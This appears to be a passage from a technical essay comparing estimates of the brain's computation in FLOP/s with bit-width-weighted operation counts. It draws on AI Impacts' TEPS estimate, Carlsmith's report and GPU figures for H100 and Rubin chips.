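AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s and gives no width for any of them. One reader asks in a comment whether they are in single or double precision. AI Impacts also derives its own estimate from traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Treating each synaptic event as one traversed edge gives the brain 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight supercomputers had about 1.9 billion TEPS for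 each trillion FLOP/s, so AI Impacts converts the brain's figure to between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Supercomputer ratings are normally for 64-bit arithmetic, so the result is probably a 64-bit figure too. Nothing in the method suggests that the brain needs 64 bits. If the same machines ran twice as fast in FP32 and their owners had quoted that speed, the estimate for the brain would have doubled.

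Other estimates start from an artificial network that does part of the brain's work. Carlsmith takes EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and runs it ten times per second. In his middle case, a network 100 times as large would match 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which scales up to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. (The figure of 10^9 appears to count each multiply-add as one FLOP, as papers on image networks often do. If so, the estimate should be twice as high.)

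The relevant width for such an estimate is the network's, regardless of the precision of a synapse. If 10^15 FLOP/s is counted as 5 × 10^14 MACs per second, the total is 5 × 10^17 BOP per second in FP32, 3 × 10^16 at 8 bits and 8 × 10^15 at 4 bits. The 4-bit network might have to be larger to make up for its lost accuracy, so the saving over FP32 could be less than 64-fold.

Even within Carlsmith's report, the brain's width depends on what is being estimated. For communication, he uses Paul Christiano's figure of about 10 bits per spike, most of which come from the spike's timing. For memory, he cites more than 5 bits per synapse, then allows about a byte and concludes that the brain's memory would fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. These figures are compatible because a spike's timing and a synapse's strength are different quantities. But multiplying them to get 10 × 8 BOP per event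 would be a mistake, because timing adds no bits to the multiplication.

### Compared with the uncertainty about the brain

Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000. Measured against an H100 in FP8, the brain's size changes by a factor of 13 depending on whether its operations are weighted as 1 × 5 or 8 × 8 bits. The largest and smallest figures in the H100 table, 3.0 and 0.0039, differ by a factor of 760, but mostly because the table includes FP32, which is poorly suited to this work. With a suitable format and the same weighting on both sides, the choice of width therefore matters much less than the estimate of how many operations the brain performs.

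The two uncertainties aren't independent, however. The bottom of Carlsmith's range corresponds to 10^13 simple synaptic events per second, or 5 × 10^13 BOP per second at 1 × 5 bits. The top, 10^17 FLOP/s, allows for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which probably needs wider numbers. If half of those operations are 32-bit multiplications, they take 5 × 10^19 BOP per second. Weighting by width then increases the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from ten thousand to a million.

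The same thing happens with real chips. At the bottom of the range, the 10^13 synaptic events need 0.01 H100s in FP8. At the top, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations need about 1,500 H100s in FP32, because they are not matrix multiplications and so can't run at the Tensor Cores' speeds. Replacing the H100s with Rubins cuts the requirement ninefold at the bottom but only halves it at the top.
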